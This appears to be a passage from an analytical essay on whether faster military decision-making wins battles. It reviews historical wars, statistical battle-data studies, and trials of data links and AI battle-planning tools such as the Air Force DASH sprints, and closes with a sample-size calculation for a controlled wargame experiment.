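At the tactical level, speed and better sensors let the Americans in the 1991 Gulf War fire first and often destroy a position before its crews could respond. At the operational level, the coalition recaptured Kuwait within days. It had much less success against mobile Scud missile launchers, whose crews could fire and drive away. DiNardo and Hughes write that the coalition probably failed to find and destroy a single one.

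The strategic result depended partly on the coalition's limited aims. War Room's *Aftermath the First Gulf War*, an Army War College podcast, attributes the rapid victory to the decision to limit the coalition's aims to driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. War on the Rocks adds that the United States ended the war haphazardly, which hurt its goals for the region. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and the confrontation with Iraq lasted another twelve years.

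### A revolution in military affairs

The victory encouraged a much larger theory that information technology and precision weapons were causing a "revolution in military affairs" that would make existing ways of fighting obsolete. Mahnken (1995), in *War in the Information Age*, predicted wars of "paralysis and shock rather than attrition". In Biddle's summary, long-range strikes would dominate, and the struggle for information would replace attempts to break through the enemy's front.

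Biddle drew a more modest conclusion from the Gulf War. He thought new technology was increasing the advantage of skilled armies over unskilled ones, but might change little when two skilled armies met. If he was right, a campaign against a careless enemy is a poor guide to a war against a careful one. He also warned against cutting training to pay for new weapons.

Supporters of the revolution searched older wars for precedents and did not always read them carefully. DiNardo and Hughes, who both taught military history, criticize a US Army document that credited Robert E. Lee's victory at Chancellorsville in 1863 to winning "his information war". They point out that the Union commander, Joseph Hooker, knew as much about Lee's movements as Lee knew about his. Hooker mistook the Confederate flanking march for a retreat. He ordered the general on the threatened flank to prepare for an attack,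 but the general ignored him.

Network-centric warfare was a plan for putting the revolution into practice. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka popularized the term in 1998. They wanted to connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that everyone shared one picture of the battle and could act on it without waiting for orders to pass through the chain of command. If one ship detects an aircraft that another is better placed to shoot down, the second ship can fire using the first one's data. Britain's current aim of linking any sensor to any weapon is closely based on this idea.

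Effects-based operations was a related theory about what to attack. Planners would start from the behaviour they wanted from the enemy and work backwards to the actions most likely to cause it. Smith's *Effects Based Operations*, a book from a Pentagon research programme, presented this as a way of applying network-centric warfare. To make a garrison leave a city, for instance, planners might bomb one electrical substation, expecting the power cut to stop the fuel pumps and the commander to withdraw before the garrison's vehicles ran out of fuel.

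Each link in such a chain can fail. The garrison may have its own generators, or its commander may decide to stay and fight. If a plan relies on five independent predictions, each 80 per cent likely to come true, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. A faster network can report a failed prediction sooner, but it does not make the prediction more likely to come true.

### Iraq from 2003

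American and British forces invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, and the Americans took Baghdad on 9 April. Commanders could follow many of their own units on a satellite-linked digital map, which helped a relatively small force move quickly. The force captured most of the southern oil wells and many important bridges before the Iraqis could destroy them.

The network was much better at showing friendly troops than enemy ones. On 3 April an American battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates near Baghdad, and that night a much larger Iraqi force attacked the battalion. Its commander, Ernest Marcone, later said he had received no warning. His troops won anyway, which gives some support to Biddle's emphasis on skill.

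American-led forces reached Baghdad three weeks after invading Iraq and achieved their operational aim, but the war did not end. An insurgency grew over the following months, and American troops stayed until December 2011, more than 450 weeks after the invasion began. Taking Baghdad a week sooner would have made almost no difference to the length of that commitment. About 140 of the nearly 4,500 Americans who died in the war had been killed by 1 May 2003, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat.

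It is less clear that the fast advance caused the later trouble. A larger force could not have moved so quickly, but this one had too few troops to guard the ministries, borders and ammunition dumps it left behind, and looters and insurgents took advantage. The American occupation authority also disbanded the Iraqi army and barred many members of Saddam's party from public jobs, however, and those decisions might have provoked an insurgency even after a slow invasion. In later years, quick raids like those in Anbar could remove individual insurgents without settling who would govern.

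In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It*, American airmen who support effects-based operations argue that their approach might have helped prevent the debacle because it would have forced planners to start with the outcome they wanted. They say General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, planned only for the major combat phase. This is a good argument for thinking about the end of a war before starting it, but not for making decisions faster during the fighting. Careful planning for an occupation would probably have taken more time.

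### Lebanon in 2006

Three years later, Israel tested some of the same ideas against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. The war began on 12 July 2006, when Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid. By Israeli accounts, aircraft destroyed dozens of Hezbollah's longer-range rocket launchers in 34 minutes on the first night. Few air forces have completed so many kill chains so quickly, but the strike depended on years of intelligence work to locate the launchers.

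Hezbollah also had thousands of short-range rockets and many small launchers that were easy to hide. It fired nearly 4,000 rockets during the war, more than 100 a day on average, and was still firing heavily on the last full day before the ceasefire of 14 August. Israel could very quickly destroy the targets it had already found, but it could not find the rest fast enough to stop the attacks.

Israeli doctrine may be part of the explanation. General James Mattis's *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* (2008) cites an American army study which found that some Israeli officers had come to believe precision air attacks could completely immobilize an enemy, with little or no need for ground troops. Their orders spoke of creating a "cognitive perception of defeat" in the enemy. Thousands of the officers who had to carry out such orders could not understand the terminology.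 Getting an order to a battalion in seconds gains little if its commander then has to work out what it means.

Mattis acknowledged that there were several reasons for the poor Israeli performance, and analysts disagree about them. Spyer's *Lebanon 2006* (2011) describes disputes over the basic facts and what kind of war it was. Some critics thought years of policing Palestinians had left Israeli soldiers unprepared for conventional combat. MERIP's *Drawing the Wrong Lessons from Israel's 2006 War* (2010) rejects that explanation and argues that conventional and counterinsurgency methods both have serious limits in such wars. Biddle and Friedman's *The 2006 Lebanon Campaign and the Future of Warfare* (2008) examines Hezbollah's conduct to assess another popular claim, that it fought much like a state's army. Israeli doctrine deserves less of the blame if Hezbollah fought well.

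The strategic result is also debatable. Israel's government had demanded the return of the two soldiers and the disarming of Hezbollah, but it did not recover the soldiers alive or disarm the group. However, Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the raid if he had known it would lead to such a war, and the border then stayed fairly quiet for years. The bombing may therefore have deterred Hezbollah, though this would be because of the amount of damage it did rather than the speed of the first night's strikes.

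### Mattis rejects effects-based operations

Mattis was head of US Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts and training for all the American services. In August 2008 he told it to stop using effects-based operations and the methods of analysis that went with them. He argued that they required knowledge of the enemy that was impossible to get and assumed that planners could predict how people would react. He thought precision strikes alone had proved ineffective in the 1991 Gulf War, the air war over Kosovo in 1999 and the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, as well as in Lebanon.

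Kosovo is a weak example. Serbia withdrew its forces after 78 days of bombing, and NATO never launched a ground invasion. The bombing plainly contributed, though historians disagree about how much, compared with Russian diplomacy and the threat of an invasion.

Mattis kept the parts of the theory that he thought could still help with what he called closed systems, such as power grids and railways, where planners can trace the connections and measure the result. His distinction is close to Lindsay's between constrained and unconstrained problems. Software can calculate which substation supplies a radar site far more reliably than it can predict whether a government will surrender after a blackout.

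Defenders of effects-based operations replied that he was attacking a distorted version of the theory. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argues that the original principles neither discouraged initiative nor required perfect intelligence, and that the fault lay in how the armed forces had applied them. That may be true, but commanders still have to use the theory in the form their staffs practise.

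Mattis still wanted armies to act quickly. He complained that effects-based planning needed ever larger staffs and hindered "rapid decisionmaking", because headquarters kept asking for more information before acting. Like Boyd, he wanted subordinates to act on a commander's clearly stated intent, which was how the Germans had gained much of their speed in 1940.

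## Statistical studies of who wins battles and wars

Statistical studies compare hundreds of battles or dozens of wars, which makes it harder to choose only the cases that suit an argument. Each study needs a list of battles or wars, a measure of success and a list of possible causes, such as numbers, weapons or wealth. Researchers then usually run a regression, a calculation that estimates how success varies with one cause when the others stay the same. If quick decisions win battles, a regression could show it, provided somebody recorded how quickly the commanders decided.

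### Two measures of success

Much of the work on battles uses a database that a private company, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO), compiled for the US Army in the 1980s. The army's 1990 version, CDB90, covers more than 600 land battles since 1600.

Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), started with 381 battles fought since 1900, of which 223 had all the data they needed. They measured success by the loss-exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. If the attacker suffers 300 casualties and the defender suffers 600, the ratio is 0.5.

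Relative numbers, the prevalence of tanks, aircraft and artillery, and how democratic each side was together explained only 4 per cent of the variation in this ratio. When Biddle and Long added schooling, recent coups and culture, the figure rose to 42 per cent. Numerical superiority had no statistically detectable effect in any version. They measured culture by each country's main religion, and the most influential pairings covered very few countries, so they acknowledge that something else about those countries may be responsible.

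In *On the production of victory* (2003), Rotte and Schmidt studied battles from 1600 to 1973 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion about numbers. They found that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout the period, although other researchers had emphasised technology. Leadership, morale and surprise also mattered.

Part of the explanation may be that Rotte and Schmidt studied who won, not the ratio of losses. Suppose 10,000 troops attack 5,000 and each side loses 2,000. The loss-exchange ratio is 1, so neither army has fought more efficiently, but the larger one has 8,000 troops left against 3,000 and will probably take the ground. The Soviet Union beat Finland in the Winter War of 1939–40 while losing more than five soldiers for every Finn. Rotte and Schmidt also included over 200 battles from before 1900, when numbers may have counted for more.

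The choice of measure would also affect any test of speed. Quick orders might let an army seize a bridge, but with very heavy loss of life. That result would count as a success in one study and a failure in the other.

Henderson and Bayer's *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compares wealth, democracy and relative military capability as predictors of who wins whole wars. Henderson and Bayer found that all three contribute to victory, but capability is the strongest and most consistent predictor. The more capable state was more likely to win whether or not it was also richer or democratic. This supports the sceptics' view that material strength matters a great deal, but it provides little evidence about how much speed would add between equally strong states.

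### Force employment

Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that the most important cause of victory is how an army uses its soldiers and weapons, which he calls force employment, and that numbers and technology cannot explain victory without it. Since 1917–18, in his account, the armies that fight best on land have used a set of methods he calls the modern system. Troops take cover, hide and spread out. They move in small groups that can act independently, while others fire at the enemy to keep its soldiers' heads down. Infantry, tanks and artillery protect one another. If a larger army neglects these methods, modern firepower may destroy its numerical advantage before the army can use it.

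Biddle tested the theory with a formal model, archival research on battles, statistics and computer simulation. In the German offensive of March 1918, the attackers broke through British lines with hardly any tanks, after more than three years in which most attacks had stalled. Biddle credits the Germans' methods and the faults of the British defence, which had too many troops near the front. In July 1944 the British had plenty of tanks and heavy bombers for Operation Goodwood, near Caen, but failed to break through. Many of their tanks advanced across open ground without enough infantry, against a German defence several miles deep. The two results are the opposite of what we would expect if weapons alone decided battles.

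Those cases are good evidence that methods can outweigh equipment, but two battles cannot show how often they do. Biddle and Long point out that the standard datasets leave out force employment, so regressions have not helped much. The weak effects of numbers and weapons in their results fit Biddle's theory, but they would fit a theory in which morale decides battles equally well. According to The Dupuy Institute, HERO's successor, Biddle has called the record of predictions based on force employment poor.

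Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested the theory on a larger set of battles in *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012). They used decisive battles and classed each result as a victory or a defeat. But researchers can tell which battles were decisive only once they know how the war ended, and such battles may differ from the many indecisive ones that came before. A link between the modern system and victory in decisive battles might therefore not hold for ordinary ones. Recording only victory or defeat also leaves out the winner's losses. China won at Lang Son in its 1979 war with Vietnam, but the Vietnamese fought well enough to convince it that going on to Hanoi would bring too many losses.

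The modern system slows an attack down because troops have to scout the ground, move from ditch to ditch and coordinate with artillery. But it also relies on small groups that make many decisions on the spot instead of waiting for headquarters, which is how the Germans gained time in 1940. An army that fights this way will often have a shorter decision time. A regression that included decision speed but left out force employment could therefore attribute the effect of good tactics to decision speed.

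### Surprise, initiative and leadership

The variables closest to tempo in the battle data are surprise, initiative and leadership. HERO's historians judged these, along with morale and logistics, for each battle from written accounts.

Reiter and Stam used those judgments to explain why democracies usually win their wars. In *Democracy and Battlefield Military Effectiveness* (1998), which covers major battles from 1800 to 1982, they found that democratic armies had better leadership, substantially better initiative and marginally better logistics. In *Democracies at War* (2002), they put the democracies' success rate at about 80 per cent and gave two reasons for it: elected leaders avoid wars they expect to lose, and soldiers from individualistic societies fight with more initiative and better leadership.

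These findings give advocates of speed some support. An army whose sergeants act without waiting for orders will usually react sooner, and Rotte and Schmidt's result suggests that surprise and leadership help to win battles. However, the table shows that each of these qualities can come from something other than a quick decision. It also includes the rate of advance, which is another variable recorded in CDB90.

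| Item in the data | How quick decisions could produce it | How it could arise without them |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | An army attacks again before the enemy has reacted to the last attack | An army prepares in secret for months, as Egypt did before crossing the Suez Canal in 1973 |
| Initiative | Junior officers exploit a gap without asking permission | One side has so many troops that it can choose where to fight |
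| Leadership | A commander notices an opening and orders an attack at once | A commander waits for the right moment, or steadies frightened troops |
| Rate of advance | New orders reach the leading tanks before they have to stop | The enemy has already withdrawn |

Hindsight is a more serious problem. A historian might know who won 100 battles but have no record of speed or initiative in any of them. If the historian credits the winner with the initiative in 70 of those battles, the data will show that the side with the initiative won 70 per cent of the time, even if speed and initiative made no difference to the results. Biddle and Long excluded the scores for surprise and morale because they preferred items that researchers can measure objectively.

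Objective proxy measures can also mislead. Biddle and Long, like Grauer and Horowitz, used the number of recent coups to measure relations between soldiers and politicians. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* argues that countries may have no coups for opposite reasons, and gives the United States and Iraq as examples. Similarly, two headquarters might both issue an order within five minutes, one because its staff had prepared well and the other because its commander had not checked the plan.

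### A study that scores decisions

One regression does include decision speed, but not as a separate variable. *The Importance of Decision-making in Major Combat Operations* (Czarnecki, 2015) analysed 96 operations and campaigns from 1939 onwards. Military officers studying with the US Naval War College read about each one and scored its success and seven possible causes of that success on seven-point scales. One of the causes, "decisions", was defined as "the degree of rationality and speed of decision-making".

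Decisions were the strongest predictor. If two operations had the same scores for everything else, the one with an extra point for decisions scored on average 0.42 points higher for success. The standardized effect was 0.40, about twice that of combat power, the only other cause with a statistically significant effect. The seven causes together explained about two-thirds of the variation in success. Czarnecki concluded that command and control is critically important.

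This is the most favourable statistical result for advocates of speed, but it cannot separate quick decisions from good ones. A commander who made a rash choice in ten minutes and one who made an excellent choice in two days might both have scored four. The regression would look the same if only rationality affected the outcome. The officers also scored the enemy only for its numbers and quality, so the data do not show which side decided faster.

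The officers knew how each operation had ended, and there are signs that this influenced their scores. Scores for decisions and success had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Czarnecki found that a single underlying factor accounted for 88 per cent of the variation shared by the seven causes, and he identified that factor as operational success itself. We would expect this if the officers had given successful operations high marks for everything. Separate groups of officers gave very similar scores to the same operations, but they all knew the results, so their agreement doesn't remove the problem.

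Czarnecki's model gives little detail on supply. He counted logistics as part of combat power, and several of the officers asked him to represent it more clearly. The larger effect of decisions in the model therefore does not show that decision speed matters more than supply.

### Disputes over the battle data

Even the basic facts in HERO's database have caused long arguments. In 1984 four army history departments checked 159 entries from eight randomly chosen battles. They judged 67 per cent to be wrong and another 18 per cent questionable.

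The compilers thought many of the corrections were worse than the original entries. The Dupuy Institute's *The History of the DuWar Data Bases* (2023) says that perhaps a third or a quarter of outside comments helped, while half would have degraded the data. The project stopped amid "much animosity". HERO and the army each computerized their own version of the data, and the army's became CDB90.

The Army Concepts Analysis Agency's *Database of Battles* (1991) describes later corrections to the data. Contractors worked through about 400 reports of problems, and a separate company started from scratch on 61 battles whose figures looked odd. The company's numbers differed substantially from HERO's in almost every case. The agency concluded that it is very difficult to make such data reliable.

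Some of the differences arise because historians seldom say whether a battle's troop strength includes cooks and drivers, or whether casualties include prisoners, so two careful people can reach different totals. Double counting was a clearer fault. A review found that 48 of 419 twentieth-century entries repeated fighting already listed under a larger formation. Biddle and Long removed the repeats, checked 33 of the remaining figures against official histories, and found that six were off by at least 20 per cent.

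They argue that such errors do not invalidate a positive finding. Random mistakes make a real relationship harder to detect, so researchers are more likely to miss it than to find one that doesn't exist. That is a reasonable defence for counts of troops and casualties, though if one cause is badly measured, a study can still attribute its effect to another factor that tends to accompany it. The defence fails for initiative or leadership if historians systematically favour the winner, because that bias creates an apparent relationship.

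The battles are not a random sample either. Biddle and Long could not tell how HERO had chosen them. The 381 battles come from only 18 of the twentieth century's 46 wars between states, and 85 per cent involve the United States, Israel or Germany. The German and Israeli armies were known for encouraging junior officers to act on their own, but they also had well-trained troops and often faced weaker opponents. With so few other countries in the data, it is hard to tell which of these advantages mattered. Henderson and Bayer had a similar problem in studying wars, because their result for democracies depended on whether they classed Israel as Western.

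### The missing times

The standard datasets do not record decision times. CDB90 lists the length of each battle in hours and minutes, and a newer dataset of military operations, which Gannon and Chávez (2023) built from Wikipedia, has start dates, end dates and durations. Researchers cannot infer decision speed from duration alone, because a battle can last three days whether its commanders take a minute or an afternoon over each order. In Grauer and colleagues' roundtable on Lindsay's book, Biddle called the human and organizational side of information in war a major gap in research on military effectiveness.

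These datasets therefore cannot prove or refute the sceptics' claim that decision speed adds little. Other causes have strong effects, but some of them may work through speed. Better-educated troops, for instance, may fight well partly because they understand a situation sooner. Biddle and Long also left 58 per cent of the variation unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that is due to speed, chance or bad data.

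The Army Concepts Analysis Agency reported that the old rule that forces stop fighting solely because of their own casualties did not match the data. Something else must help to make them stop, which could be the confusion that Boyd expected a faster enemy to cause, an open flank or a lack of ammunition. To tell these apart, researchers would need to follow each side through the battle, and the agency complained that it lacked figures for the intermediate stages. Without those figures, nobody can check whether a faster side's small gains accumulate.

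A better dataset would record when a report reached a headquarters, when the commander issued an order, when the troops acted on it and whether the report was true. It would need the times for both sides, because tempo is relative. The monthly cycle-time reports that Hegseth ordered could supply some of these times for American forces, but not for an enemy.

A study of whether faster decisions win battles would need a large sample. Suppose the two sides are otherwise equal and the faster one wins 60 per cent of the time. Researchers would need about 190 independent battles to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that from a coin toss by the usual statistical standard. If the faster side wins 55 per cent of the time, they would need about 780, roughly twice as many as Biddle and Long started with. They would need still more if the sides differed in numbers, supply or skill, or if several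 battles came from the same campaign.

Some of the data already exist. Targeting software can automatically store the time of each report and approval. The US Army has collected radio tapes, digital data and after-action reviews from its large training centres, where researchers could time both sides. For real wars, they could begin with the Second World War, since many units on each side kept war diaries and message logs that recorded times. Someone would have to match the entries battle by battle, preferably without knowing who won.

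## Experiments, exercises and wargames

Armed forces that run their own trials can time every decision, choose which side gets the better equipment and repeat the fight. American forces tested networks in this way in the 1990s and have tested AI planning tools since 2025. Some of the best evidence that faster information helps comes from these trials.

### Fighters with a data link

In the mid-1990s the US Air Force, at the request of Congress, compared two groups of F-15 fighters that differed only in how they communicated. One group had only voice radio, and the other also had Link 16, a data link that shows every pilot the aircraft that any member of the group has detected. Pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties in mock fights that ranged from two F-15s against two opponents to eight against sixteen. A radar plane guided the F-15s in both groups, and their opponents always had only voice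 radio.

RAND, an American research organization, analysed the results in 2005. By day, the F-15s with voice radio shot down 3.10 opponents for each aircraft they lost, while those with Link 16 shot down 8.11. By night, the ratios were 3.62 and 9.40.

Link 16 helped because speech is slow. A controller could read out about three aircraft positions every ten seconds, so listing nine aircraft would take half a minute. A jet flying at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres in that time. Link 16 can carry 128 position reports a second and shows them on a screen, so pilots don't have to build a picture in their heads while listening for the next report.

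Pilots told RAND that this left them more time to decide, but the trial did not measure how long their decisions took. The evidence comes from formal interviews with two pilots and discussions with four others. Some of the tactics they described had little to do with deciding quickly. A wingman who no longer had to guard against unseen attackers could join the attack, which doubled the pair's firepower. In one kind of ambush, some F-15s waited with their radars off, or hid in a canyon, while another chased an opponent towards them.

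The trial is therefore strong evidence that sharing information helps in air combat, but weaker evidence that faster decisions do. Pilots still made every decision to fire. The results also cannot show how much of the advantage would remain if both sides had a data link, which is the situation officials worried about China have in mind.

### The Stryker brigade

A companion case study, also from 2005, looked at the US Army's first Stryker brigade, an infantry force with wheeled armoured vehicles and a digital network. Researchers compared its attack on a mock town at a Louisiana training centre with the usual performance of light infantry brigades there. The Stryker brigade suffered about one casualty for each one it inflicted, compared with about ten for the light infantry. Major command decisions took about three hours instead of a day or more.

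Few other studies report both decision times and casualties for the same force, but in this one much more than the decision time had changed. The Stryker brigade also carried its infantry in armoured vehicles and had a reconnaissance squadron to find the enemy first. Soldiers who approach a defended town on foot would probably suffer more casualties even if their headquarters worked equally fast. The comparison supports buying the whole package, but it does not show how much of the benefit would come from the three-hour decision alone.

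### Plans in under a minute

In April 2025, the Air Force began a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one narrow part of a headquarters' work. Air battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft during a fight, then tried the tools. The Air Force said that in the first trial AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

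The more striking figures come from the later trials, and they are easy to mix up. MASH, the last in the table, combined several tools.

| Trial | People alone | With AI tools | Quality of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | About the same as people's, though some AI plans were not viable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48 per cent of people's plans viable; 97 per cent for the best AI tool |
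| MASH, May 2026 | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 taskings in the same time | No score published |

In DASH 2, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the wing that hosts the trials, writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent.

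Major General Robert Claude was more cautious with reporters. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the software's errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". His account is consistent with the claim that the software was about as accurate as people, since people make subtle errors too.

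Checking the plans reduces the gain in speed. Breaking Defense compared plans per second and calculated that the software was 400 times faster than people. The wait for the first batch fell by a factor of 120, from sixteen minutes for three plans to eight seconds for ten. If an officer then needs two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes twenty minutes, which is longer than people needed to write three. An officer who checks only three finishes in just over six minutes but leaves the other seven unread.

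DASH 3 produced the figures most favourable to AI. Six companies and an in-house team built tools to generate courses of action, such as a bomber's route to a target and the refuelling, jamming and other support it would need. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the results and quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, as saying the team saw no hallucinations (invented outputs).

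The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for people's typical performance. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best crew, or the average tool and the average crew. Ohlund also described the AI as "up to 90% faster", which would cut nineteen minutes to about two, so the figure of under one minute may come from different runs.

Ohlund gave most of the other caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Before the trial, people and software received the same package of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company with the best tool had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The times of nineteen minutes and one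 minute exclude that preparation. In a war with settled data formats, a company might do this work once and benefit for months, but an unfamiliar enemy jammer could require someone to repeat part of it.

The organizers also deliberately made the test hard for people by putting the crews under time pressure and giving them problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, although most had trained for air operations. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. Under stress, people forgot parts of the briefing that the software retained. The software's advantage is realistic, because staffs do get tired and face unfamiliar problems, but a well-practised crew planning an ordinary air strike would probably score much better than 48 per cent.

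The share of all plans that are viable can be misleading, because a commander usually carries out only one. If a crew writes three plans and each independently has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 86 per cent. The crew still has to recognize which one. With software whose plans are viable 97 per cent of the time, the crew has much less of that work to do, and this may matter more than the eighteen minutes.

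Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that forces can execute. If every step took nineteen minutes, cutting this one to a minute would shorten the process by about 7 per cent. Ohlund's team intends to build tools for the other steps, and MASH was an early attempt to combine tools for some of the steps. One tool identified what the sensors had found, another matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and a third proposed courses of action.

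DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* quotes an air battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, who compared his team's performance using the tool with its performance "a week ago". The team had also had a week's practice, so the software may not account for the whole improvement from one tasking to five or six. To separate the two effects, half the teams would have to start with the tool and half without it, then swap. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way but that early trends showed a large gain in speed.

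### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known wargame supporting the sceptical case is Millennium Challenge, held in the summer of 2002. Joint Forces Command, which Mattis later headed, spent about $250 million on it to test ideas from the revolution in military affairs, including effects-based operations. It had some 13,500 participants and combined live troops with computer simulation. The American side, Blue, had the better sensors and networks. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, a weaker state in the Persian Gulf region.

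Van Riper expected Blue to intercept his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When the American fleet came within reach, he attacked first, with a large salvo of missiles and swarms of small boats. The simulation counted sixteen American ships as sunk. The organizers refloated them, restarted the exercise and restricted what Red could do, for example by telling it to switch on air-defence radars that Blue wanted to destroy. Van Riper gave up command of Red in protest and said that the organizers had scripted the result. They replied that thousands of live troops were waiting to practise the later phases and could not be sent home because of a simulated defeat.

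Blue's defeat shows that a force with faster communications can lose badly to one that sends messages by motorcycle, but not that slow decisions are harmless. Van Riper struck before Blue expected it, and the attack took only minutes. He could rely on slow messages because his subordinates already knew what to do when the time came, much as Boyd and the Prussians recommended. Red also had surprise and the first shot, and a single game cannot separate their effects from that of the couriers. After the restart, the exercise was even less useful as a test because Red was no longer free to exploit Blue's mistakes.

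### Large headquarters

Jim Storr, a retired British infantry officer, has watched many headquarters on exercises and compared them with those of the Second World War. In *Something Rotten* (2022) he argues that Western armies' headquarters have grown far too large, and that this makes them slow. More staff officers produce more briefings and longer orders, which other staff officers have to read and coordinate.

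The number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of people. Twenty officers form 190 pairs, and 200 officers form 19,900. No headquarters needs every pair to talk, but each new branch may want to see a draft before it goes out. If four branches each hold a draft for an hour, software that writes it in one minute instead of twenty will cut the total time from four hours and twenty minutes to four hours and one minute, while dropping one branch from the list would save an hour.

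Storr's evidence comes from observation rather than a controlled trial, so it cannot isolate the effect of headquarters size. A modern division coordinates drones, satellites, electronic warfare and legal advice, which a division in 1944 hardly had to consider. Some of the extra staff may be needed for that work and may not be causing the delay. A convincing test would give headquarters of different sizes the same problem.

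Storr only partly supports the sceptics. He wants quick decisions and thinks a roughly right plan now is usually better than an excellent one later, but he disagrees with people who expect technology to provide the speed. On his account, an army could gain much of that speed by cutting headquarters staff, without giving software any authority. AI might make those cuts easier by doing some of the staff's work. It could also make headquarters larger, if a staff that receives 300 options for each problem recruits more people to compare them.

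### A flawed plan at the Army War College

Faster advice can also slow a team down later. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame set in the Pacific and held at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organizers allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources.

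The players discovered this thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team had anchored on the first answer, judging later ideas against it instead of starting again. Wilcox and Metcalf report that this delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

In an exercise earlier that month, on a Chinese cyberattack, a different group of officers was not anchored in this way and finally proposed a policy far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. The software's output did not mention Taiwan, which Wilcox and Metcalf treat as a failure of abductive reasoning, but the officers did not raise it either. Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call the evidence from both events anecdotal.

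GPT-4o was more than a year old when the games were played, and later models have far surpassed it. A current model would be much less likely to forget a limit on resources. But anchoring is a human fault, and better software could make it worse by giving people fewer reasons to check the output. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic and came to trust the tools during the trial, while describing some of their plans as "about 80% solutions".

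Even so, a staff can check less without getting worse results if better software makes fewer mistakes. If 20 plans in every 100 are flawed and the staff catch 18 of them, two flawed plans go ahead. If better software produces only one flawed plan in 100, at most one goes ahead, even if the staff catch nothing. The sceptics' worry is stronger where an enemy can trigger the same flaw repeatedly, because a staff that has stopped checking will approve the same bad plan each time.

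### Testing speed by adding a delay

Most of these trials measured how fast people worked or how good their plans looked. The few that measured who did better in a fight changed several things at once.

| Trial | What differed | Decision times recorded? | Result of a fight recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | Communications and the tactics they allowed | No | Yes, kill ratios |
| Stryker brigade | Network, vehicles, reconnaissance and organization | Yes | Yes, casualties |
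| DASH 2 and 3 | AI planning tools | Yes | No |
| Millennium Challenge | Nearly everything about the two sides | No | Yes, until the restart |
| Army War College, July 2025 | Advice from an AI system | No | Yes, but for one game |

A viable plan is one that the available forces could carry out. Both sides in a battle may have a viable plan, and one side will still lose. The Air Force's trials assume that the faster planner wins and do not test whether this is true. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission*, opens by stating that American forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary" and calls this the driving force behind MASH.

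The most recent DASH trial came a little closer to a controlled experiment. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, software scored the crews' performance in real time, first in baseline runs and then with the companies' tools. In the same article, Ohlund said that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time", and that later experiments would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those experiments would test judgment better but still would not isolate the effect of speed.

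Isolating the effect of decision speed would take a controlled experiment. Two teams, Blue and Red, receive identical forces, information and opening plans, and play on a map that favours neither. In half the games, chosen at random, a computer holds each of Red's orders for ten minutes before passing it to Red's troops, who carry on with their previous orders in the meantime. Red's commander cannot revise an order during the delay. If Blue wins clearly more often in those games than in the others, the delay is the reason.

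The number of games depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Let *p*₁ be Blue's chance of winning without the delay and *p*₂ its chance when Red is delayed. The number of games needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The figure 7.85 comes from two common standards, a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect when the delay has none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the expected effect if it exists.

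| Blue's win rate without the delay | Blue's win rate with Red delayed | Games in each group | Games in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | About 1,560 | About 3,120 |
| 50% | 60% | About 385 | About 770 |
| 50% | 70% | About 90 | About 180 |

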